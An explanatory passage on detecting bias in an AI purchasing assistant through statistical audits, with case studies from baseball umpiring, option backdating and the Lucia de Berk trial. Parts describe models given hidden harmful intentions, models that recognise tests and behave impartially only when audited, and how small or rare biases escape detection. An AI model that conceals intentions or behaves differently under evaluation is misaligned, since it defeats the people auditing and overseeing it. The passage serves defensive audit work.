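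Some of these features will predict the outcome only because they accompany something else. In American politics, for instance, mentions of national parks can predict a speaker's party because public land is unevenly distributed across states. Likewise, bids that mention a nearby depot might win more often because they promise faster delivery. To address this, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, divide the documents into groups defined by the researcher and give small groups more weight. They tested the method on summaries of congressional bills, arranged so that the true differences were known. When the relevant topics were scarce, its descriptions scored 0.73 out of 1 for similarity to the true differences, compared with 0.39 for the ordinary method. Detecting a feature that helps bids in one group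 and hurts them in another requires a different version of the method, which estimates a separate effect for each group.

Language models can also propose candidate features directly. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave a model 30 example cases from each of three tasks (hiring, loan approval and university admissions) and asked what might influence a decision. They didn't show it any decisions, so it couldn't pick features that matched them by chance. The researchers then created pairs of cases that differed in one proposed feature, and used McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction on up to 2,500 cases per feature. They reported only biases that the tested models rarely mentioned in their reasoning.

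The search rediscovered gender and race preferences that earlier researchers had found by hand, and it found others they hadn't listed. One model favoured Spanish-speaking job applicants by 4 percentage points, although the job description listed no language requirement. Two models approved more loans when the application had a formal tone. The tested models are old, so these preferences may have disappeared, but the procedure works with any model an auditor can query.

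Arcuschin and colleagues also secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise certain features. The procedure detected 34 of the 40 planted biases and got the direction right every time. But the test mostly measures the later steps, because the researchers supplied the features. They acknowledge that the procedure can't find a bias that nobody proposes. A language model shown ordinary purchasing files might suggest price, speed and nationality, but it is unlikely to suggest a freight company in which the software vendor owns shares.

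### Adding up evidence of a hidden intention

An auditor with a list of possible intentions can also look for traces of them in what a system writes. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, does this with likelihood ratios. Amram secretly instructed a model to love either owls or trains, then had it continue sequences of numbers. A base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no training as an assistant, calculated how probable each sequence would be if an owl-loving assistant had written it, and how probable if a train-loving one had. The score for a sequence x is

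log P(x | assistant loves owls) − log P(x | assistant loves trains)

and Amram adds up the scores of several sequences, much as Wald's test adds up evidence from several decisions.

For one sequence, the chance that a random owl-lover's output scored higher than a random train-lover's was 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing. When scores were added up over 30 sequences, the chance was 0.96, close to the 0.95 expected if every sequence supplied the same amount of independent evidence.

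Amram also instructed a model to secretly want to harm the user but act helpful, harmless and honest. After removing noticeably suspicious answers, Amram compared the rest with answers from a model that had no such instruction. Totals over 30 answers separated the two sets with a score of 0.94. When asked directly which instruction had produced the answers, GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 and the model that had written them scored 0.36. Given six instructions to choose from, the base model picked the right one 56 percent of the time from 30 answers, compared with 17 percent for guessing.

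The method depends heavily on which hypotheses are on the list. A vague one, such as "an assistant with a hidden intention", mostly detected whether the model had received any instruction, even the harmless one about owls. The raw scores also overstate the evidence, so an auditor would need to calibrate them for each pair of hypotheses before treating them as true likelihood ratios. Amram put the intentions in the models' instructions, but a real hidden intention might come from training and leave different traces.

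More importantly for an audit of decisions, the method detects traces of intention in text and does not measure bias in the system's choices. When Amram gave the secretly hostile model opportunities to do harm, it did harm no more often than the uninstructed model. Conversely, an assistant that favours A because the software lists bids alphabetically is biased but has no intention to detect. An auditor could still use the method on the purchasing assistant's written reasons to rank the candidate aims, then test the leading ones against its awards.

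## How a biased system could stay undetected and what auditors can do

A bias can escape an audit without anyone hiding it if it is too small to detect in the recorded decisions or appears only in situations the auditor rarely sees. Bias is harder to detect when a system behaves differently under testing or a company controls what the auditor sees. In each case, auditors can use statistics to quantify much of what they could miss.

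### The square-root limit

Suppose a bias shifts k of n close calls to supplier A, and an impartial assistant would split them evenly. Chance alone gives A's total a standard deviation of √n / 2, so the expected test score is

z = k / (√n / 2)

A one-sided test with a 5 percent false alarm rate flags scores above 1.645. If the bias raises the expected score from 0 to 1, luck has to supply the other 0.645, which happens about 26 percent of the time. The auditor will therefore miss this bias about three times in four. Setting z to 1 gives the number of close calls it can shift:

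k = √n / 2

| Close calls | Awards shifted | Share of close calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 158 | 0.16% |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% |

The total bias that can go undetected grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so it becomes a smaller share of them as the number rises. If the bias is spread evenly over the close calls, no other test that uses the same wins and losses and has a 5 percent false alarm rate would catch it more often. The purchasing assistant's 100 extra awards are more than six times the limit for 1,000 close calls.

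The limit applies to the whole record, so auditors should keep old decisions. If the assistant handles 1,000 close calls a year and shifts 16 of them every year, each annual test has a 26 percent chance of detecting the bias, while a single test of ten years' decisions has a 94 percent chance. Starting a new test whenever the model changes loses this advantage, so the auditor should also run one test across all versions for whether the company's purchasing as a whole favours A.

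Engineers have found the same limit for hidden messages. If someone is monitoring a noisy channel, the number of bits a sender can transmit unnoticed grows only with the square root of the number of times the sender uses the channel (*From Classical to Quantum Channels*, 2026). This limit can fail when the observer doesn't know exactly how the channel behaves without a message. The number of hidden bits can then grow in direct proportion to the number of uses, however long the observer watches.

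Auditors have the same problem with an uncertain baseline. If an impartial assistant might give A anything from 49 to 51 percent of the close calls, a result of 51 percent could always have come from an impartial assistant. A bias of 1 point could then go undetected while shifting 10 awards in 1,000 or 1,000 in 100,000. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) argues that earlier studies overstated how well messages stay hidden, because they considered only the observer's worst case. Similarly, an auditor who knows that 51 percent is possible but unlikely for an impartial assistant can still learn something from that result. But a better baseline will help more than a longer record, and paired tests with the bids in random order avoid the problem.

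### Weighting decisions by what is at stake

The square-root limit bounds the number of shifted decisions but not the harm they do. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 close calls are over contracts worth $10,000 each and the other ten are over contracts worth $1 million each. An assistant that gives A all ten large contracts and splits the rest evenly shifts only five awards, for a score of 0.3, but those five awards are worth $5 million.

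To detect this, the auditor can weight each award by its value:

Z = Σ vᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ) / √( Σ vᵢ² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) )

Here vᵢ is the value of contract i, xᵢ is 1 if A wins it and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the probability that an impartial assistant would choose A. In the example, Z is 3.1. When a few contracts make up most of the total value, the normal curve can be inaccurate, so the auditor should also calculate the probability directly. An impartial assistant would give A all ten large contracts about once in 1,000 tries.

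The weighted test is much worse at finding a general bias. If A wins 60 percent of the close calls of every size, the count gives a score of 6.3, but the weighted test gives an expected score of only 1.3 because chance results on the ten large contracts outweigh everything else. It makes sense to run both tests and allow each a 2.5 percent false alarm rate. The weights don't have to be based on money, and a hospital might weight decisions by the risk to the patient.

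Weighting doesn't remove the limit. A bias that keeps the weighted score at 1 can still move about $1.6 million in this example. If the same total were spread equally over the 1,000 contracts, such a bias could move only about $0.3 million. When so much depends on ten decisions, a company should probably have people make them.

### Biases confined to rare conditions

A bias that affects only 1 percent of close calls takes a long time to show up in totals, so the auditor should divide the cases into strata, such as types of order, and sample enough cases from each.

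Suppose there are 20 types of order, emergency orders are 1 percent of close calls, and A wins 75 percent of those. A random sample of 1,000 close calls contains about ten emergency orders. With a Bonferroni correction for the 20 types, the auditor can flag a group of ten only if A wins all of them, which happens 6 percent of the time. If the auditor instead takes 50 close calls of each type, the total is still 1,000, but the chance of catching the bias rises to 75 percent. If the archive contains fewer than 50 emergency close calls, the auditor can write realistic ones.

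Auditors need targeted tests even when they have very large samples. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes testing new models on a large sample of past conversations, and says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000. A behaviour that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

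No stratum covers a condition that nobody has thought of, so the list of candidate beneficiaries should also guide the choice of strata.

### Systems that recognise an audit

If a system can tell a test from real work, it may behave well only during the test. Current AI models have some of this ability. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use and asked which were which. The chance that a model scored a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. Among the proprietary models, the newest from each developer did best.

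The benchmark measures whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they do so unprompted or act on it. However, OpenAI says on its alignment blog that awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment evaluation results. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that when models respond to test conditions, evaluators should narrow the claims they make about deployment.

An assistant can badly weaken an audit even if it recognises only some of the test files. Suppose it gives supplier A 60 percent of live close calls, but recognises 80 percent of the auditor's test files and treats the suppliers equally in those. The measured bias falls from 10 points to 2, and the auditor needs about 3,900 close calls instead of 155 to detect it.

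The best countermeasure is to audit live decisions, choosing them at random after the assistant has made them, so the assistant has no test to recognise. If it treated every live decision impartially in case someone checked, the company would still get the impartial decisions it wanted.

An auditor can't tell from live decisions what the assistant would have done if the names had been swapped, so reruns are still needed, and they should look as much like live work as possible. OpenAI's method takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last response and has the new model write a replacement. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost 100 percent of the items in traditional evaluations. The replays also predicted how often undesirable behaviour would occur after release, with a median error of a factor of 1.5.

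An assistant that uses software tools is harder to replay, because the tools may return different results the second time. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses, then had a second program try to tell the real run from the simulated one. The program initially chose wrongly 11.6 percent of the time. After the imitating model got access to the original run, the files involved and a database of past tool responses, the error rate rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

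A replay may still contain clues that it is a test. Li and colleagues found that every judging model rated transcripts by Claude models as more like real use, and that the difference remained after another model rewrote up to the last nine messages. A new model that reads an old model's messages might notice something similar, although OpenAI's figures suggest that this mattered little for GPT-5.2.

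Outside auditors usually don't have private conversations to replay. When OpenAI replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is accurate enough to find large problems but not a bias of a few points. An auditor of the purchasing assistant would do better to insist on the company's own recent tenders.

### Baseball umpires and electronic monitoring

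A well-known study of baseball umpires reported bias that seemed to depend on whether the umpires were monitored, although later researchers have disputed this finding. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike, which helps the pitcher, or a ball, which helps the batter. In the early 2000s, Major League Baseball used a camera system called QuesTec to check these calls in only some ballparks.

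*Strike Three* (Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues, 2011) reported that umpires called fewer strikes for pitchers of a different race or ethnicity, mainly when the umpires were under little scrutiny. According to *Caught Looking*, a Baseball Prospectus review of this research, the study covered more than 3.5 million pitches from 2004 to 2008. Across all parks, the full model found no statistically significant bias. In parks not monitored by QuesTec, umpires were 0.59 percentage points more likely to call a strike when the pitcher's race matched theirs. QuesTec lowered that figure by 1.07 points, more than cancelling it. The bias also faded in well-attended games and on pitches that could end a batter's turn. An auditor who tested only the overall record, or only the monitored parks, would have missed the bias.

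Tainsky, Mills and Winfree (2012), in *Further Examination of Potential Discrimination Among MLB Umpires*, found little evidence of bias in data from 1997 to 2008. They traced most of the disagreement with the 2011 study to one modelling choice. Some pitchers get more called strikes than others, and both studies represented this with constants for each pitcher. The 2011 study used two constants per pitcher, one for parks with QuesTec and one for parks without. When Tainsky and colleagues used a single constant, the effect of monitoring on bias was no longer statistically significant.

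Either choice is defensible. All the studies found more called strikes in monitored parks, and Baseball Prospectus points out that some players and umpires may have adjusted to the cameras more than others, which would justify two constants. The studies also had little data on some pairings, despite covering millions of pitches. From 2004 to 2008, Black umpires judged only about 2,550 pitches by Black pitchers, and one umpire, whom the two studies classified differently, made about a tenth of all calls by minority umpires.

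*The Connection Between Race and Called Strikes and Balls* (Hamrick and Rasp, 2015) examined the 1989 to 2010 seasons and also found no convincing evidence of racial bias. Monitoring did not consistently change how umpires treated players of different races. A later thesis, *Would “Robot Umpires” Reduce Discrimination?*, used 13 years of pitch-tracking data to identify wrong calls, which is a better baseline than the overall strike rate. Baseball Prospectus' *Moonshot* reports that the thesis did find discrimination, but cautions that it doesn't settle the question.

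The umpire study is therefore more useful as a method for finding bias that depends on monitoring than as evidence that such bias existed. A company can run a cleaner test because it can choose at random which decisions to monitor openly. It could tell the assistant in a random half of its live close calls that a reviewer will check the award, then compare A's share of awards in the two halves. Detecting a 10-percentage-point difference would take about 620 close calls. But the notice will make no difference if the assistant already assumes that someone checks every award.

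### Checking the auditor's data against independent sources

Random sampling doesn't make an audit reliable if the company can alter or withhold records. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, note that researchers found inconsistencies in data Meta had given them through a sharing programme. Faulty data isn't always deliberate, but a company that faces penalties has a reason to give auditors fairer-looking answers than it gives customers, a practice researchers call fairwashing.

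If a company alters its answers to make its selection rates look equal, some of the altered answers will be wrong. An auditor can look for signs of this manipulation by counting how often the company's answers disagree with a set of reliably labeled cases. The labels must be private, because a company that knows what the auditor will accept as honest can always find answers that seem both honest and fair, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove.

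Private labels help less when the task is difficult, because models make mistakes even without manipulation, so altered answers can pass for ordinary errors. In experiments with census data and photographs of celebrities, simulated companies could conceal gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When the researchers based the detection threshold on the error rate of the best available model and raised the number of queries from 100 to 5,000, the gap a company could hide shrank towards zero on the easy task of recognising smiles. In the other three tests, some of the gap stayed hidden. Private labels would not help with close calls, since either supplier is a defensible choice.

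Auditors can instead compare what they see with what customers see. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues show in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that this can work even if the second source is imperfect. They cite the 2024 European elections, when researchers found that data from TikTok's official data service did not match its public site.

In one simulation, a model predicts high incomes for women 24 percent as often as for men. The company shows the auditor an altered version that changes some of the women's low-income predictions to high-income ones. Once it changes about 32 percent of them, the auditor can no longer distinguish the altered version from one that passes the four-fifths rule. To detect this, the auditor also compares some answers with those of the public version. Because the public version doesn't record gender, the auditor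 guesses it from first names. These guesses are right 94.2 percent of the time, so even an honest company will produce some mismatches. The auditor raises an alarm only if there are more mismatches than wrong guesses would explain.

With 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries, the auditor caught the manipulation 70 percent of the time. With about 340, the detection rate reached 100 percent, but the estimate of the bias became less precise. The expected number of mismatches has to come from an outside source, because a company that supplies the number can declare one high enough to cover its alterations.

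Supplier B is the obvious independent source for checking the purchasing assistant's record. To make A's 600 wins and B's 400 look even, someone would have to leave out 200 of A's wins, which are a third of the 600 close calls that B lost. If they did, and the auditor asked B for its copies of ten randomly chosen losing bids from those close calls, there is a 98 percent chance that at least one would be missing from the company's record. A few honest filing errors are likely, so the auditor should first find out how often records go missing for reasons unrelated to who won. Bank payments and delivery receipts can confirm the winners. The company can also send the auditor a copy of each decision as the assistant makes it, before anyone knows the totals.

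### Selective reporting that leaves no trace

Sometimes an auditor sees only summary results, such as the test scores a vendor publishes from its own audits. Faridani (2026) proves in *When is p-hacking detectable?* that in some cases an auditor can't tell from the scores alone whether the vendor left out unflattering ones, no matter how many scores there are.

The proof concerns the t-statistics in published research, which are estimated effects divided by their standard errors. If researchers report honestly, each t-statistic is the true effect, measured in standard errors, plus normally distributed noise. Selective reporting is undetectable if the reported t-statistics have exactly the distribution that honest reporting of some other set of true effects would produce.

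Suppose true effects vary between studies along a normal curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Every researcher runs two analyses with independent noise and reports the larger result. The reported number is then

(one normal draw) + (the larger of two normal draws)

where the first part is the true effect and the second is the selected noise. Now suppose another group of researchers reports everything honestly, but their true effects happen to be distributed like the larger of two normal draws. Their results are the same sum with the labels exchanged, so the two sets of published numbers have identical distributions. A reader who assumed honesty would conclude that the average effect was 0.56 standard errors, when it was really zero.

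Understating the standard error can be just as hard to detect. If every true effect is zero and researchers report half the correct standard error, about 33 percent of their results will be statistically significant instead of 5 percent. The published numbers will look exactly like correctly reported results from a field where the true effects vary widely.

Other kinds of selection leave a trace. If researchers run a second analysis only when the first isn't significant, the distribution of results has a jump at the significance threshold. Faridani designed a test that will find every detectable kind of selection, given enough data. It found distortions in a set of 19,155 results from economics journals but none in a set of 17,680 from large medical trials. The medical results may still have been affected by selection, because some kinds are undetectable.

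Faridani also proves a stricter version of the square-root limit. When true effects vary over a continuous range and the share of selective reporters is around 1/√n, where n is the number of results, no valid test can detect the selective reporting at a rate higher than its false alarm rate. By contrast, a bias at the limit in the purchasing example raised the chance of a flag from 5 to 26 percent.

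An auditor who receives only scores should ask for the decisions behind them and a log of every analysis the vendor ran. With the decisions, the auditor can calculate m-values for the vendor's results. For future audits, the vendor can register its plan with an outsider before collecting data, so a missing result is easy to notice.

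## What a detected pattern shows about its cause

Once an auditor trusts the data, a surplus of awards to supplier A can support three claims of increasing strength. The table shows which other explanations the auditor must rule out before making each claim.

| Claim | Rival explanations | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The surplus isn't chance | Luck, or a long search for patterns | A small p-value that allows for related decisions and for the search |
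| The assistant causes it | Better bids from A, or a selective record | A change in A's share when the auditor changes what the assistant sees but keeps the offers the same |
| The assistant or its maker intends it | List order, early luck, or a side effect of training | Instructions, payments or messages, or favouritism that follows A's owner from one company name to another |

### Base rates and the prosecutor's fallacy

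Auditors can easily overstate how strongly a detected pattern rules out chance. Suppose 1 purchasing system in 1,000 is biased, and an auditor tests 100,000 systems with a 5 percent false alarm rate and 80 percent power. The test flags 80 of the 100 biased systems and 4,995 of the 99,900 unbiased ones, so about 1.6 percent of the 5,075 flagged systems are biased.

The same calculation works for a single system if the auditor uses odds:

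odds of bias after a flag = odds before × (power / false alarm rate)

Here the flag multiplies the odds of bias by 0.80/0.05 = 16, but those odds started at 1 to 999. Nobody knows what share of real purchasing systems is biased, so the auditor should try several values. If that share is 1 in 10, the same flag is right 64 percent of the time.

Reading the 5 percent false alarm rate as a 5 percent chance that a flagged system is unbiased is the prosecutor's fallacy, the same mistake as reading a p-value as the probability that the result was due to chance. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a Royal Statistical Society guide about health workers suspected of killing patients, illustrates the fallacy with the example that a dog probably has four legs, but an animal with four legs probably isn't a dog. Perhaps one health worker in millions is such a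 killer. If the odds start at 1 in 5 million, a cluster of deaths that is a million times more probable under murder than under chance leaves only about a 17 percent probability of murder.

A much stricter test can make chance an unlikely explanation for a detected pattern. With about five times as many decisions, the auditor can cut the false alarm rate to one in a million and keep the power at 80 percent. The test then flags, on average, 80 biased systems and 0.1 unbiased ones.

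But suppose another 1,000 of the systems are impartial and received better bids from one supplier, for reasons missing from the record. If their surpluses are as large as those of the biased systems, the strict test flags 800 of them. Only 80 of the 880 flagged systems, or 9 percent, are biased. An even stricter test would not raise this share, because it would remove both kinds of system at the same rate.

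If the biased systems respond to the supplier's name, a different kind of test can separate them from the impartial ones. The auditor reruns cases from all 880 systems with the names exchanged. With 80 percent power and a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, this test flags 64 biased systems and about one impartial one.

### How researchers identified stock option backdating

Financial economists once faced a similar problem with executive pay. A stock option lets an executive buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the award. The lower the price that day, the more the option is worth.

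Lie (2004), in *On the timing of CEO stock option awards*, studied 5,977 awards to American chief executives between 1992 and 2002. Some companies made awards on about the same date every year, but 1,668 awards clearly followed no such schedule. Over the 30 trading days before those awards, the companies' shares did about 3 percent worse than a standard market model predicted. Over the next 30 days they did almost 4 percent better.

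The pattern was too regular to be luck, but it had several possible causes. Executives might have arranged awards just before they expected the price to rise, or held back good news until after the awards. Lie proposed that some companies looked back for a day when the price had been low and used it as the award date.

To separate these explanations, Lie looked at the part of each share's price movement due to the overall market. Executives know things about their own companies but are unlikely to know that the whole market will rise over the next two days. These market-driven returns were also unusually low before the awards and unusually high afterwards, which fits choosing award dates in hindsight better than predicting the market. Lie conceded that executives might be able to forecast the market, and that this evidence would make it hard or impossible to prove backdating in individual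 cases.

A change in the reporting rules provided a better test. Executives had been able to wait until after the end of the company's financial year to report an award. From August 29, 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave them two business days, which left little time to look back for a low price. The new deadline did not stop executives from timing awards around future news. In *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, Heron and Lie compared market-adjusted share returns before and after the change.

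| Unscheduled awards to chief executives | 30 trading days up to the award | 30 trading days after |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rule, large companies | −5.61% | +3.67% |
| After the rule, large companies | −1.03% | +0.99% |
| After the rule, all companies, reported within one day | −0.35% | +0.27% |
| After the rule, all companies, reported more than three days later | −3.14% | +7.31% |

Most of the pattern disappeared when the rule took effect. Executives might have become more careful because of the Enron scandal, which had broken shortly before. But that wouldn't explain why the pattern remained strong among awards reported late and vanished among those reported within a day. The late reporters might have differed from other companies in some other way, but they didn't choose when the rule changed. The two comparisons have different weaknesses, so their agreement is strong evidence that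 backdating was the main cause.

Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, then estimated how common the practice was. Without manipulation, a share should do worse after an award than before it about half the time. If companies manipulate a fraction p of awards, and the share always does better after those, then

p = 1 − 2q

where q is the fraction of awards after which the share did worse. In 39,888 awards, q was about 43 percent, which gives a p of about 14 percent. Among unscheduled awards priced at the market, the estimate was 23.0 percent before the rule and 10.0 percent afterwards. For awards reported within one day, it was only 0.3 percent. The formula also counts other kinds of manipulation, but this last figure suggests that they were rare.

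Proving that a particular company had backdated options required documents. By March 2007, 257 companies had announced internal reviews or come under federal investigation. Investigators at Mercury Interactive, a software company, found 49 cases of backdating. At Peregrine Systems, the SEC alleged that the administrator of the option plan searched the period between board meetings for the day with the lowest share price.

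A company can test its purchasing assistant in the same way, by removing one suspected cause and leaving the others. It could hide the suppliers' names from the assistant in a random half of live close calls. If A wins 60 percent with names and 50 percent without, the names are causing the difference. If A wins 60 percent either way, the company can try shuffling the order of the bids. Choosing the cases at random gives clearer evidence than the backdating study, because a scandal or a change in fuel prices would affect both halves equally.

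### The wrongful conviction of Lucia de Berk

Dutch investigators also started from a pattern that seemed too regular to be luck, and they reached the wrong conclusion. In 2003 a court convicted Lucia de Berk, a paediatric nurse, of four murders and three attempted murders. An appeal court increased the murder convictions to seven. Judges acquitted her at a retrial in 2010.

Colleagues had gossiped about de Berk for months before a child's sudden death set off an investigation. The hospital counted eight incidents in 1,029 shifts on the ward, all during de Berk's shifts (Gill, Fenton and colleagues, 2021, *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases*). A criminologist combined this with data from two wards where de Berk had worked earlier and told the court that the probability of such a coincidence was 1 in 342 million.

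The most basic error was in choosing which incidents to count. According to Gill's *There to care; not to kill* (2026), medical experts told the court they would normally have considered some incidents natural, but classed them as unnatural because de Berk was present. The count also left out events that raised no suspicion because de Berk was absent. Lie, by contrast, collected awards from a commercial database using a fixed rule that did not depend on later share prices.

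An audit of the purchasing assistant could go wrong in the same way. Suppose A and B each win 500 of 1,000 close calls, and reviewers who already suspect favouritism mark 20 percent of A's wins as questionable but only 10 percent of B's. A then has 100 of the 150 questionable awards. A split this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in 30,000 times, yet the assistant did nothing wrong. Green and colleagues recommend keeping experts blind to such information, so the company's reviewers should judge each file without knowing who won.

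The criminologist also multiplied the p-values from the three wards. A nurse with an unremarkable p-value of 0.5 on each ward would have a product of 0.125. That looks like a 1-in-8 coincidence, but about two-thirds of innocent nurses would have a product at least that small. Gill estimates that this mistake exaggerated the evidence by a factor of 1,000.

Finally, the calculation assumed that incidents were equally likely in every shift. Green and colleagues describe a hospital where most deaths happened in the morning, when more nurses were on duty. A conscientious nurse may also notice a death sooner, so it is recorded in that nurse's shift instead of the next one. Around the time de Berk qualified for harder tasks, managers began moving babies with genetic defects from intensive care to her ward.

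Green and colleagues say the true probability of so many deaths by chance may have been as high as 1 in 25. Gill, who co-wrote their guide and played a major part in the campaign to free de Berk, now gives 1 in 50. Even at that rate, about 20 of every 1,000 innocent nurses would have a record as bad as hers.

The appeal judges wrote that their verdict rested on medical evidence and that no probability calculation played a part in it. But the pattern had already influenced the medical experts. A toxicologist concluded that one baby had died of poisoning with digoxin, a heart drug. Other toxicologists later disputed this, partly because doctors had earlier treated the baby with the drug, and organs can store it and release it after death. Prosecutors took diary entries about a secret compulsion as a sign of murder, while de Berk said they referred to reading tarot cards for patients. An auditor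 who tells a reviewer about a suspicious total and then treats the reviewer's suspicion as further evidence counts the total twice.

The court had in effect considered only murder and coincidence, so anything that made coincidence less likely seemed to prove murder. Other causes are easy to miss. When babies died on a ward in Toronto, a nurse was suspected until investigators learned that new latex products in feeding tubes and bottles could have caused the deaths. On an English ward, the death rate rose on the date the hospital changed its milk formula supplier.

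Some courts have been more careful about inferring a cause from a pattern. Jane Bolding, an American nurse, was the main nurse on duty for 57 cardiac arrests, while no other nurse had more than five in comparable periods. An expert put the probability of this happening by chance at 1 in 100 trillion. A judge acquitted her in 1988 because the figures showed only that she had been at the scene. Lord Rodger, a British judge, wrote that a court should not infer a cause from a statistical association "without further, non-statistical evidence".

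Rerunning the purchasing assistant with the suppliers' names exchanged can show that the names change its decisions, but not whether anyone intended that. No such test was possible in de Berk's case, because nobody could rerun the shifts on her ward with another nurse.

### Biases that nobody intended

An AI system can acquire a directional bias from its own experience, even if it starts with none. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. The model advises the mayor of an invented city on 40 job openings. For each opening, it chooses among four applicants, one from each of four invented groups (Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki), and is then told whether the person succeeded. Every applicant has a 90 percent chance of success in every job, but the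 model isn't given that figure.

The jobs were of four kinds, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. To measure how strongly a model sorted the groups into different kinds of job, the researchers calculated

stratification = 2 + Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

for each group, where pⱼ is the share of the group's hires in job type j, and averaged the results. The score is 0 if a group's hires are spread evenly over the four types and 2 if they are all of one type.

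Random hiring scored 0.25, because chance alone doesn't divide 40 openings evenly. People scored 0.84. The leading models of the time averaged 1.39, the score a group gets when 85 percent of its hires are in one type of job and 15 percent in another. OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83.

The models had generalised from early luck. If a Tufa did well as a doctor, the model tended to send more Tufas to similar jobs, and it rarely tried the other groups enough to learn that they were just as good. The groups usually ended up in different jobs on each run, so a fixed prejudice from the training data can't explain most of the sorting. But Claude Sonnet 4 may have had some fixed preferences, because its assignments varied much less from run to run when it answered without writing out its reasoning.

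Asking the models to be fair helped much less than offering them a bonus for variety. The bonus shrank each time a model hired from the same group for the same kind of job, and it led almost all the models to spread the groups across jobs more evenly than random hiring would. These models are now old, but within each family the newer and larger ones sorted people more strongly, so current models may still have the problem.

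A purchasing assistant that remembers past deliveries could develop the same habit. If its first few orders from A arrive on time, it may keep choosing A, and B never builds a record. To test for this, the company can start ten copies with empty memories and run them through simulated orders in which both suppliers are equally reliable and the bids appear in random order. If early luck determines which supplier a copy favours, about half the copies should come to favour A, and the chance that all ten do is 1 in 1,024.

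Other biases come from training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) compares models of the same design before and after they were trained to follow instructions and human preferences. The models were only slightly sensitive to applicants' demographics before this training and far more sensitive after it. They generally favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. Comparing versions shows which stage of development introduced a bias, but developers may have introduced it unintentionally.

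Models can also imitate behaviour that reveals no preference. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave ChatGPT-4o and Qwen reports of other people's actions that clearly gave no evidence of what those people wanted. The models still tended to copy them. An assistant that reads years of orders placed with A might keep choosing A, even if the file records that B was closed at the time.

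Sometimes the supplier causes the bias by accident. *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, 2026) reports that screening systems may favour résumés written by the same AI model that screens them. If A happens to write its bids with the model behind the purchasing assistant, it could gain an advantage that neither company knows about.

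Comparing models from different developers can help identify the source of a bias. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) finds that hiring biases are correlated across models from ten providers. If competing companies' models all favour A in the same files, a secret plan by one developer is unlikely, and shared training data or similar training methods are more plausible explanations. If only one developer's model favours A, and that developer owns shares in A, the auditor has more reason to look for intent.

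### Evidence of intent

Documents provide the most direct evidence of a maker's intent. Statistical monitoring could in principle have flagged the family doctor Harold Shipman years before his arrest, but Green and colleagues note that the prosecution relied on other evidence, including altered medical records. Police also found that patients' wills had been changed in Shipman's favour. For a purchasing assistant, the equivalents are hidden instructions to prefer A, training examples in which A always wins, and payments from A to the software vendor. The auditor should also find out who could have changed the training data, since an outsider may have planted the bias without the maker's knowledge.

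If there are no such documents, the auditor can test whether the assistant pursues A's interests or just responds to A's name. Suppose A's owner also controls a reseller with a different name. The auditor adds a note to each of the reseller's files, naming A's owner as the reseller's owner in half of them and an unrelated owner in the other half. If the reseller wins more often when the note links it to A, the assistant is responding to ownership as well as to the name. The auditor can then change the note to say that A has been sold. If the assistant stops favouring A and starts favouring the seller's other companies, a simple habit of choosing A becomes a poor explanation.

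Even this wouldn't prove a hidden plan, because the assistant might have learned that companies in that group are reliable. The auditor should therefore include delivery records that show the companies are equally reliable. The pattern also wouldn't show who gave the assistant the preference. But a maker's denial would be less convincing if the favouritism shifted from company to company as the maker's investments did.

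### Disparity, justification and alternatives

American discrimination law offers a way to respond to a disparity without settling the question of intent. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an electricity company that required a high school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate, and the company hadn't shown that they had anything to do with doing the jobs well. The Court ruled against it without finding that it meant to discriminate. In 1991 Congress wrote the resulting sequence into the Civil Rights Act:

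1. The person suing shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer must show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that a less harmful alternative would meet the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

The law doesn't protect supplier B in this way, but the company can follow the same steps. If the auditor shows that the assistant's preference for speed gives A 100 extra awards, the company then has to justify the preference. In one file, the assistant paid A 2 percent more for delivery three days sooner, which makes sense only if each day is worth at least 0.67 percent of the price. The choice was sound if late parts stop the production line and cost the company 1 percent of the price a day, but B should have won if a day's delay costs only 0.3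 percent.

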